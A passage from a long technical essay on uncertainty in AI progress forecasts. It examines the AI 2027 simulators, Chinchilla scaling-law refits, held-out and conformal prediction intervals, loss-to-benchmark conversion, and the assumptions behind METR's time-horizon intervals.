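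Lifland's own intuitions don't quite fit the formula either. He estimated how hard it is to move between horizons of various lengths, without checking what his answers would imply. His estimates implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last from hours to weeks, and about 30% easier from weeks to years. The December model uses a single rate in each run, with a median of 8%. He concludes that the formula is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but keeps it because he found nothing better that was comparably simple. The simulation leaves out this discrepancy, even though its direction is known.

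titotal also noticed that the accelerating curve reaches infinity at a date that does not depend on the starting horizon. As n grows, the formula above approaches T/(1 − r), or 45 months with the April values. If the horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the time to reach 20,000 hours would have risen only from 37 months to 45. The modellers reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the systems are. This rescues the formula, but it means the two inputs can't vary independently. An analyst who changed only the starting horizon to see how much it mattered would get a misleading answer.

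titotal thought that the simulators' ranges, though wide, severely understated the uncertainty. The modellers agree to some extent, saying they have additional uncertainty that the model leaves out. The two sides disagree more about how to respond. titotal would not base important decisions on a model without strong theory or successful tests behind it, and prefers plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The modellers answer that people have to make decisions that depend on the date anyway, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. Both positions are compatible with publishing the simulations, as long as readers know how much of the result is judgement.

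Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies subject influential models of AI progress to adversarial scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling. In this case the scrutiny came from an outsider who worked through the code and from a small bounty for errors.

### Revisions as evidence of model error

Nobody can yet score these forecasts against the arrival of a superhuman coder, but revisions offer weaker evidence of their accuracy. When a forecaster changes the equations, how far the predicted date moves gives some idea of how wrong the earlier equations could have been.

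Lifland's median from the original time-horizon simulator was August 2027. In May 2025, he revised the simulator after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, and the median became February 2029. Most of the change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which alone added 13 months. The later correction to the multiplier moved the median to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

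The new median lies well inside the original 80% interval, which ran from October 2025 to 2039, so the revision does not show that the interval was too narrow. The interval was already so wide that adding model error would have changed its upper end little. The revisions roughly doubled the median wait, from 2.3 years to 4.6. If the logarithm of the wait is treated as normal above the median, adding an independent error with a standard deviation of that size would have moved the upper end only from 2039 to about 2042. The error distorted the median date and the probability for 2027, the year in the scenario's title, much more than the upper end.

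The change from the April simulator to the December one was larger. With median parameters and accelerating doublings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up of research before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Equations and code |
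| Compute for experiments added as an input to research | 1 year | Equations |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year | Inputs |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year | Parameters |

Revised parameters and inputs therefore explain about two of the five years. The other three come from the form of the model and mistakes in implementing it, which were the same in every random draw. This is the clearest evidence in these forecasts that model inadequacy can affect a result as much as new parameter estimates do.

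Davidson's model is a counterexample. Compute and algorithms both progressed faster than he had assumed. Updating those values without changing his equations moves the date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, a shift of about a decade in the opposite direction.

In 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one update. Revising a single parameter can easily produce a shift of that size. The previous December he had found that the simulator gave 2034 with constant doubling times, and 2030 when he shortened the doubling time to about four months, the recent pace. Changing the model's form also had a large effect. Replacing accelerating doublings with constant ones, with his other parameters unchanged, had delayed the date by five years. Goldstein and colleagues would call this five-year delay a measurement of internal discrepancy, and it is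 larger than the shift in his published median.

Lifland takes some encouragement from the revisions, because his overall forecast of 2030, made in April 2025, now looks better to him than the simulator's 2028. However, he is comparing both forecasts with his own later models, not with an outcome. The comparison suggests that his judgement anticipated his next simulator, but it does not show that either is right.

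### Grading the predictions for 2025

Parts of *AI 2027* can be graded sooner, because the scenario and its simulators also imply time horizons for 2025. The 80% horizon grew more slowly that year than Lifland's median parameters implied, and the slower growth accounts for 0.6 of the five years in the table above. The AI Futures Project adds that the grade leaves out a strong result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon.

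Even one measurement can support different grades. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, against the simulator's starting value of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. Counted from that model's release in late February, the horizon was doubling every seven months, well short of the simulator's 4.5. Counted from the forecast's publication at the start of April, when the simulation begins, the *Response* gives about four months, which would be slightly ahead. (The dates in fact give a little over five months, so the forecast comes out slightly behind.)

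In spring 2025 Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another contributor to *AI 2027*, shared a graph in which new AI models landed near the scenario's accelerating curve. Kokotajlo said at the time that it was much too early to judge. This apparent success didn't test the simulator, because the curve was an illustration that no simulator run had produced. Its code also contained an error that made growth in 2025 too fast. The modellers argue that the simulator's central path was lower in 2025, so compared with that path, the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates. They also say the results are evidence mostly about the speed of doubling and hardly at all about whether doublings accelerate. On the April values, the accelerating and constant curves differ by only 20 minutes after a year, so a forecast can be accurate for 2025 while the assumption that determines its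 later dates remains untested.

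## Scaling-law forecasts and the error of the fitted form

A scaling law is narrower in scope than a simulator of AI progress, and developers can test it sooner. It predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, whatever the date, so anyone who can afford a larger training run can compare the prediction with the result. (Forecasting a date also requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow.) Researchers have made many such comparisons, which show how a fitted curve can fail outside the range of its data and how well different uncertainty intervals allow for that failure.

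### The loss formula and its fit

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models and in 2022 used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. Their formula is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (AI researchers usually call the weights parameters, which is easy to confuse with the five parameters of the formula.) E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

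An optimiser fits the formula's five parameters by comparing the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses of every training run. It minimises the sum of the errors under the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few outlying runs don't dominate the fit. The optimiser can get stuck at values that are only locally best, so researchers usually start it from a grid of several thousand points and keep the best result.

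Most published intervals come from a bootstrap. The analyst resamples the original runs with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the formula to this sample, repeats this thousands of times and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. Extending each refitted curve to a larger model gives an interval for that model's predicted loss.

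This interval reflects how much the curve would have changed if the developer had trained a different set of similar models. It is conditional on the formula, because every refit uses the same one. Bryant and Liu (2026) add in *Practical Scaling Laws* that, like the confidence interval for a trend line, it leaves out the scatter of new observations and shrinks as data accumulate, even if the formula is wrong.

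### The Chinchilla refit

The best-known error in a scaling-law interval was more basic than a wrong formula. Developers use the law to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. If compute is proportional to N × D, the loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to compute raised to the power

$$a=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for *a*. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, thought this implausibly narrow and tried to reproduce it. DeepMind had not released the data, so Besiroglu's team reconstructed 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. They set aside five outliers, refitted the formula to the other 240 and ran 4,000 bootstraps.

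| Parameter | Original value | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.018) |

The refit's 80% interval for a is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would have needed about 600,000 training runs (240 × 50²), and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

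One of the original lead authors later explained that the team had averaged the misses over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the optimiser stopped too early. In the bootstrap, the parameters therefore barely moved from their starting values, and the refits all looked alike. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes an independent reading of a Chinchilla figure that gave an interval 0.045 wide. The narrow interval came back when each refit started from the fit to the full data, a common shortcut.

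The mistake changed how much training data the fit recommended. The original parameters imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per weight. The refit implies about 20, which matches how DeepMind trained Chinchilla and what its two other methods of analysis recommended. Rounding also mattered, since using the published β of 0.28 in place of 0.2849 raises the data term by about 13% for a typical training set.

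For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the refit gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. The floor E makes up most of the total, so at larger scales the forecast depends mainly on how well the runs determine E. Its standard error of 0.03 is about a fifth of the loss that further scaling could remove.

The corrected interval is a sound estimate of parameter uncertainty, but it leaves out model inadequacy, as the five outliers show. Those runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and some larger models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. They were the only runs that the formula clearly fitted badly. Excluding them is reasonable for planning an ordinary training run, but it also removes the clearest sign of model inadequacy from the data, and the standard errors then come only from runs that fit the formula.

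### Two curves that agree on the data

A wrong formula can also fit every run reasonably well. In an invented example, C is a training run's compute as a multiple of the smallest run's, and the developer divides compute sensibly between size and data, so the loss depends on C alone. One candidate formula has a floor of 1.8 and the other has no floor:

| C | 1.8 + 1.2C^(−0.15) | 3.0C^(−0.0432) |
|---|---|---|
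| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 2.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 1.65 |

The curves differ by at most about 0.07 between C = 1 and C = 1,000, but by 0.30 at C = 1,000,000.

Suppose the curve with the floor is the true one. A forecaster has 13 noise-free runs, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from C = 1 to C = 1,000, and fits a power law without a floor. Least squares on the logarithms gives 2.95C^(−0.043), and every run is within 2% of this fitted curve. For a new run at C = 1,000,000, the usual formula gives a 90% prediction interval of 1.58 to 1.67. The true loss is 1.95, more than ten standard errors above the centre of the interval.

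In the notation used for simulators, the discrepancy δ is at most about 0.05 within the data and grows to 0.32 at the target. As with the trend line, the prediction interval widens with distance only to allow for error in the slope and level. A plot of the residuals would show the runs at both ends above the curve and those in the middle below it, but a few per cent of noise would make that pattern hard to see.

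In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) draw a similar band around a synthetic forecast and label the band conditional on the power law and on a known floor. They describe the power law as a middle stretch between the irreducible floor and a plateau where the model has too little data to do better than guessing. An exponent fitted there describes only the range and type of model it came from.

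### Many fits of the same formula

Putting a floor in the formula would fix the invented example, but the forecaster would then have to estimate the floor from the data too. A lower floor with a smaller exponent can fit nearly as well as a higher floor with a larger one. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found two versions of the same power-law formula that both came within 1% of the best possible fitting score on one synthetic set of runs. At 300 times the range of the data, they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

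They also tested four published sets of real runs. They fitted the five-parameter formula to each set in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points, and then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between the resulting curves by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the true optimum.

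These large factors in compute correspond to small differences in loss. On the invented curve with a floor, increasing compute from C = 1,000,000 by a factor of 14 lowers the loss by only 0.05, and increasing it by a factor of 146 lowers the loss by 0.08. An error of 0.05 in the loss may be tolerable in a forecast of loss but far too large in a forecast of how much compute a developer must buy to reach a target.

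To map the near-best fits, Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter raises every predicted loss within the data. The predictions at the lowest and highest corners of a box of parameter values then limit every prediction inside it. If these limits show that every fit in the box is worse than one already found, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again. A variant of the search gives guaranteed limits on the prediction at a chosen scale. With three parameters, each limit took under a minute in their main example. With five parameters and tight tolerances, the search exceeded their compute budget, so they explored the four real sets with a less rigorous search that can only understate the spread.

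These limits are useful because they don't depend on where an optimiser stops. They aren't a probability interval, though, because the analyst chooses how much worse than the best fit a curve may be, and that choice doesn't imply any coverage probability. Every curve inside the limits also has the same form. In the invented example, even exact limits on all the near-best power laws without a floor would have missed the true loss.

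### Broken power laws and the unified form

One response to a possibly wrong form is to use a more flexible one. A broken power law, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows the slope on a log-log plot to change. With one break it can be written as

$$L(C)=E+b\,C^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{C^{c_1}}{d}\right)^{1/|f|}\right)^{-f}$$

Well before the break, the excess loss over E falls with exponent c₀. The break comes where C^(c₁) equals d. Beyond it, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁ if f is positive and c₀ − c₁ if f is negative. The size of f determines how sharp the change is. Each extra break adds three parameters.

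The flexibility of a broken power law helps if the data reach the break. Suppose that in the invented example the curve 3.0C^(−0.0432) has a sharp break at C = 10,000. If the exponent halves there, the loss at C = 1,000,000 is 1.82 instead of 1.65, and if it doubles, the loss is 1.35. All three curves are identical up to the break, so runs up to C = 1,000 can't determine its position, size or direction. A broken power law fitted to those runs would forecast either no break or a break fitted to noise.

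Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the idea to many inputs at once, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights). The outer layer of their formula is

$$y=a_0+\left(\frac{1}{G+O}+\frac{1}{a_2}\right)^{-1}$$

Here y is the loss or error rate and a₀ is its best attainable value. G combines broken power laws in all the inputs, with extra terms for a bottleneck in a single input and for badly chosen settings. O is the additional error from overfitting, which occurs when a model memorises its training data. When G + O is small, y is close to a₀ + G + O. When G + O is large, y levels off at a₀ + a₂, as an error rate does when a model is guessing.

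Caballero and colleagues judge formulas by their errors on runs left out of the fit, which is the right test, and report that their formula extrapolates considerably better than earlier ones. One of their examples extends ten times beyond the data in several inputs at once. They also argue that including more inputs can only improve predictions or leave them unchanged, because a standard inequality in information theory shows that knowing more relevant facts cannot increase the average uncertainty about an outcome. The inequality applies to someone who knows the true relation between the inputs and the outcome. A forecaster has to estimate that relation from a limited number of runs, and more parameters can make the estimate worse.

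Bryant and Liu provide evidence on both sides. They propose a formula of their own with eight parameters:

$$L=E+(L_0-E)\frac{h}{1+h},\qquad h=\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{T^{\beta}}+\frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{D^{\omega}}$$

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, D is the number of distinct examples, and T is the number of examples the model sees, including repeats. The last term in h represents overfitting. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, this one can describe a large model trained for many passes over a small data set. The loss it predicts never exceeds L₀, whereas the loss predicted by the Chinchilla formula grows without limit as the data shrink.

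They tested it against other formulas on nine sets of runs. For each set, they withheld roughly the top tenth of runs by compute, fitted the formulas to the rest and predicted the withheld runs. They then repeated the test, withholding the runs with the most data instead. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The table shows typical errors in the logarithm of the loss (0.02 means about 2%) for the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and for TinyStories, a set of small language models trained on simple stories. The "fit" columns show errors when the formulas were fitted to all the runs, and the "held out" columns show errors on the withheld runs with the most compute.

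| Formula | Chinchilla runs, fit | Chinchilla runs, held out | TinyStories, fit | TinyStories, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.137 | 0.167 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated data | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Broken power law, two breaks | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.196 | 0.336 |
| Bryant and Liu | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.183 |

On the Chinchilla runs, the richer formula's held-out error was about two thirds lower than the Chinchilla formula's. On TinyStories it had the best fit of the four, but its held-out error was more than twice as large and slightly worse than the plain Chinchilla formula's, which could not have been predicted from the fit. The broken power law did badly on both sets, but Bryant and Liu followed the usual practice of combining all its inputs into a single number, so the result is weak evidence about the value of breaks.

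A better formula reduces the part of δ that its new terms can represent, but it doesn't provide a standard deviation for the rest. Bootstrapping the new formula still takes its form as given.

### Intervals from held-out scales

Bryant and Liu drew the same lesson from their failures and built intervals from errors on held-out runs. Their method is a form of conformal prediction, which turns a record of past errors into an interval without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. To predict a more expensive run, the analyst does the following:

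1. Sort the existing runs by compute and cut the list at 40%.
2. Fit the formula to the runs below the cut.
3. Predict every run above the cut, in slices of 10%, and record each error e = ln(predicted loss) − ln(actual loss).
4. Move the cut up by 5% and repeat, stopping once the cut has passed 85%.
5. Sort all n errors from lowest to highest and read off the interval.

If L̂ is the predicted loss of the new run, the 90% interval is

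$$\left[\hat L\,e^{-e_{(k)}},\ \hat L\,e^{-e_{(n+1-k)}}\right],\qquad k=\lceil 0.95\,(n+1)\rceil$$

where e₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest error and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. If the formula has usually predicted too low a loss, most of the errors are negative and the interval moves upwards. The method can therefore correct a bias as well as widen the range, and it does so without a prior on δ.

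The forecaster can apply a simplified version of this to the 13 invented runs, still using the power law without a floor. The forecaster fits the five smallest runs and predicts the other eight, then fits the smallest six and predicts the other seven, and so on up to eleven. This gives 35 errors, all negative, from −0.006 to −0.076, because the true curve keeps flattening. With so few errors, the 90% interval uses the two extremes, and at C = 1,000,000 it runs from 1.64 to 1.76. This interval is wider than the ordinary prediction interval of 1.58 to 1.67 and closer to the true loss of 1.95, but still well below it.

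It misses because of the method's main assumption, that the errors are exchangeable. This means their order carries no information, so the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. If that holds, the new error falls between the chosen limits at least 90% of the time, however wrong the formula is. But the new run is by design the largest, and errors tend to grow the further a prediction reaches beyond the runs it is based on. In the example, the longest held-out prediction reached 100 times beyond its runs and most reached much less far, but the forecast reaches 1,000 times beyond.

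Bryant and Liu recognise the problem, so they choose held-out runs along the axis they want to extrapolate. This makes the old errors more like the new one, but still not exchangeable with it. The interval also applies the same percentage margins to a run slightly beyond the data as to one a thousand times beyond. The recorded errors are not independent either, since every round predicts the largest runs again from fits that share most of their data. The interval therefore rests on less evidence than the number of errors suggests.

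In their results, the intervals were narrow for the Chinchilla runs and wide for TinyStories under every formula they plotted. The method's advantage is that it detected which set was hard to extrapolate. They also repeated other researchers' longer-range test, which fits a formula to 400 runs and predicts seven larger ones. Their formula predicted the seven closely, with narrow intervals, while the Chinchilla formula predicted too high a loss and had a wider interval.

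The seven runs used 1.7 to 5.4 times more compute than the fitted ones. If the compute of the largest training runs quadrupled every year, a factor of 5.4 would be about 15 months of growth. Seven outcomes are also too few to measure coverage. Intervals that really covered only 65% of independent outcomes would still contain all seven about one time in twenty.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Few people want a forecast of loss for its own sake. To forecast a capability, an analyst usually adds a second fitted curve that converts loss into a benchmark score. The common choice is a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which starts at the score from guessing and rises to a ceiling as the loss falls. If g is this curve and the errors are independent, the variance of the predicted score is roughly

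$$\text{Var(score)}\approx g'(L)^2\,\text{Var}(L)+\text{Var}(\delta_g)+\text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the loss multiplied by the squared slope of the conversion curve. The term δ_g is the error of the curve itself, and ε is the noise in the measured score.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) offers a rare measurement of δ_g alone. The researchers fitted a logistic curve for each of 66 benchmark tasks and gave it the true loss at the time being forecast, so none of the error came from predicting the loss. The predicted scores were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. The error was around four times as large for model families left out of the fit as for new runs of familiar models. Broken power laws, also given the true loss, did about as badly on new families.

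In an invented example, scores on a four-option test rise along a logistic curve from 25% to 100% as loss falls. The curve is steepest at a loss of 1.9, where the score rises by about 1.9 points for every 0.01 drop in loss. A forecaster predicts a loss of 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.03, which gives the score a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Converting loss to score adds an average error of 3.56 points, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 4.5 if the errors are normal. The combined standard deviation is √(5.6² + 4.5²) = 7.2 points, and the 80% interval runs from 53% to 72%. The choice of loss formula can matter far more than either error. On the same curve, the loss forecasts of 1.95 and 1.65 from the earlier example become scores of 53% and 94%.

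The errors may not be independent if the analyst fitted both curves to the same runs. The shape of the conversion curve is also doubtful for some tasks, because scores on them stay flat or get worse as models grow. Averaging over tasks also hides large differences in error. The logistic curve's average error was 1.7 points on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and 6.5 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

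One way to reduce the error on new families is to model how families differ. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give each AI model a short list of unobserved skills, s, such as mathematics or following instructions. The skills and the expected benchmark score are

$$s=u+Wx,\qquad \text{score}=g_0+\frac{1-g_0}{1+e^{-(\lambda\cdot s+b)}}$$

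The vector x holds the model's size and training data, and W describes how they affect the skills. All models in a family share the term u, which represents differences in architecture and training method. The parameter g₀ is the score from guessing, λ describes how much the benchmark depends on each skill, and b sets the benchmark's difficulty. The actual score follows a beta distribution around the expected score, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

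Cai and colleagues use this to construct prediction intervals for models that nobody has tested on a benchmark. These intervals can account separately for uncertainty about u and scatter in the score, which a single curve for all families would combine. But the intervals are also conditional on assumptions, namely the logistic shape, the linear effect of size and the normal distribution of u. Cai and colleagues write that their theory measures uncertainty "under the fitted latent-variable model", and that the families are a working grouping and not a random sample of all possible families. A family with a new kind of training could therefore fall well outside the assumed distribution. They evaluated the approach on hundreds of models and 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, but those data cannot be used to test predictions for models larger than any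 listed there.

Hu and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network. They trained it on the training histories of 144 language models, with up to a billion weights each, to predict later benchmark scores from earlier ones. The network also receives the probabilities that the language model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens, which contain more information than the average loss. Its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for the logistic curve, even though the logistic curve was given the future loss.

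The network predicts five quantiles of the score, including the 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80% interval. For a quantile τ, training penalises a prediction q of the actual score y by

$$\tau\,(y-q)\ \text{ if } y\ge q,\qquad (1-\tau)\,(q-y)\ \text{ otherwise}$$

At the 90th percentile, the penalty for predicting too low is nine times the penalty for predicting too high by the same amount, so the total penalty is smallest when about 90% of scores fall below the prediction. Like the weather service's temperature margins, the interval therefore includes whatever model error was present in the training histories.

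On test runs, the nominal 80% intervals covered 77.6% of the scores. This is close to the target, and the test is much larger than one with seven outcomes. The test runs included new random seeds, a new training data set and new model families with up to 12 billion weights, 12 times as many as the largest model in the network's training data. One of the new models had a different architecture. However, the 77.6% pools all the test runs, so higher coverage on familiar families could hide lower coverage on unfamiliar ones.

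The forecasts were also short-range within each run. The network was given the scores from the first fifth of training and predicted the rest, so its furthest forecast was for five times the compute already used on that model. Those early scores show how a new model differs from earlier ones, but they do not exist for a model whose training has not begun, so a long-range forecaster could not use the network this way.

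## Capability trends over time and what their intervals omit

The simplest capability forecasts extrapolate a measured capability over time, without using model size, training data or loss. METR's time horizon suits this approach because it has no maximum score. METR also publishes an interval with each measurement and has examined in some detail what those intervals omit.

### From task attempts to a trend line

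METR's test suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. In an analysis from March 2026, METR sets out the statistical model behind the horizons. If a task takes a skilled person a time t, the AI model's probability of success is

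$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the two parameters:

$$h_{80}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The predicted success rate is 98% for a one-minute task, 82% for a one-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

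METR fits h and β separately for each AI model, by maximising

$$\sum_t w_t\left[S_t\ln p(t)+(1-S_t)\ln(1-p(t))\right]$$

where S_t is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. The weight w_t is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family, so that a family of 20 near-identical tasks doesn't dominate the result.

The 95% interval comes from a bootstrap with three levels, which resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

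The trend comes from a second fit, which uses the horizons estimated by the first. METR takes the AI models that had the longest horizon of any model when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons against release date.

### What the interval includes

The bootstrap measures how much a horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Swapping a few tasks can move the horizon considerably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated results page, reports for example that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

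In a note on the limitations of its time-horizon measure, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author, who helped develop the measure, says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Differences between models are somewhat more certain than the horizons themselves, because the models attempt the same tasks, and the same tasks tend to be hard for all of them.

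Adding tasks narrows the interval. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The bootstrap treats every task length as exact, so the interval omits any error in those estimates.

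### What the interval omits

The interval is conditional on the logistic curve. AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, but a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. With a horizon of 12 hours, a one-minute task has a failure probability of 0.14% at a slope of 1 and 1.9% at a slope of 0.6. A single failure is about 14 times as probable under the shallower curve, so it shifts the fit towards a shallower slope. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the hard end, so flattening the curve raises the 50% horizon.

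METR edited the data for Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR also tried about ten other ways of turning success rates into a horizon, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and averages that assume no formula. For recent AI models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then left out each task family in turn and compared how well the methods predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI models predicted best, though several others came close.

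The intervals also omit noise in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably shorter than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data usually include large errors. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method suggests that the best AI models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

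Finally, the bootstrap intervals do not allow for the possibility that scores on public tasks are systematically too high. Roughly 15% of the tasks have public descriptions and solutions. Removing them changes most 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but lowers that of Opus 4.6 by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, and treats the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter. The bootstrap captures some of this sensitivity, because some of its samples contain few public tasks by chance.

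For Opus 4.6, the choices compare as follows (values marked "about" are worked back from METR's percentage changes):

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Tasks under 15 minutes all counted as successes | 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
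| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

METR says that reasonable choices generally leave the horizon inside the published interval, and this is true of most choices made one at a time. But every change in the table lowers the 50% horizon, and the horizon in the last row is less than half that in the first. A forecaster who only widened the interval around 12 hours would miss this downward shift. In the terms used for simulators, the discrepancy δ appears to have a negative mean as well as a variance.

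Some evidence points in the other direction. METR calculates task lengths from successful human attempts only, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times also widens the intervals by 14%. METR's author says top engineers would finish the tasks faster than the people METR hired, which would lower the horizons. The level of the horizon therefore depends on conventions that resampling cannot settle.

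A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. The fitting code penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow and raised recent 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. Resampling could not have revealed this mistake or the coding error in the AI Futures Project's simulator.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

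An error that grows with the horizon can distort the slope. METR's noise correction follows this pattern, since it hardly changes the 50% horizons of AI models before Opus 4.5. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, released about a year apart, the horizon grew from one hour to twelve, which implies a doubling time of about 3.3 months. If the later figure is really 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time is about four months. A line fitted through many AI models would change less than this comparison of two. ErnestScribbler also describes a bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short, and the estimated trend would be too slow.

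Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether doubling a time horizon means the same thing at every length. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models, using a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted withheld results better than METR's did.

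This might explain part of the rapid growth since 2024, because the best AI models started that year with horizons of a few minutes and passed quickly through the flat region. It can't explain all of the growth, since the twelvefold increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 took place entirely above 30 minutes.

### The choice of fitting window

METR's January 2026 update reports three doubling times. They differ only in how far back the data go. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, they imply:

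| AI models released since | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours | 158 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours | 574 hours |
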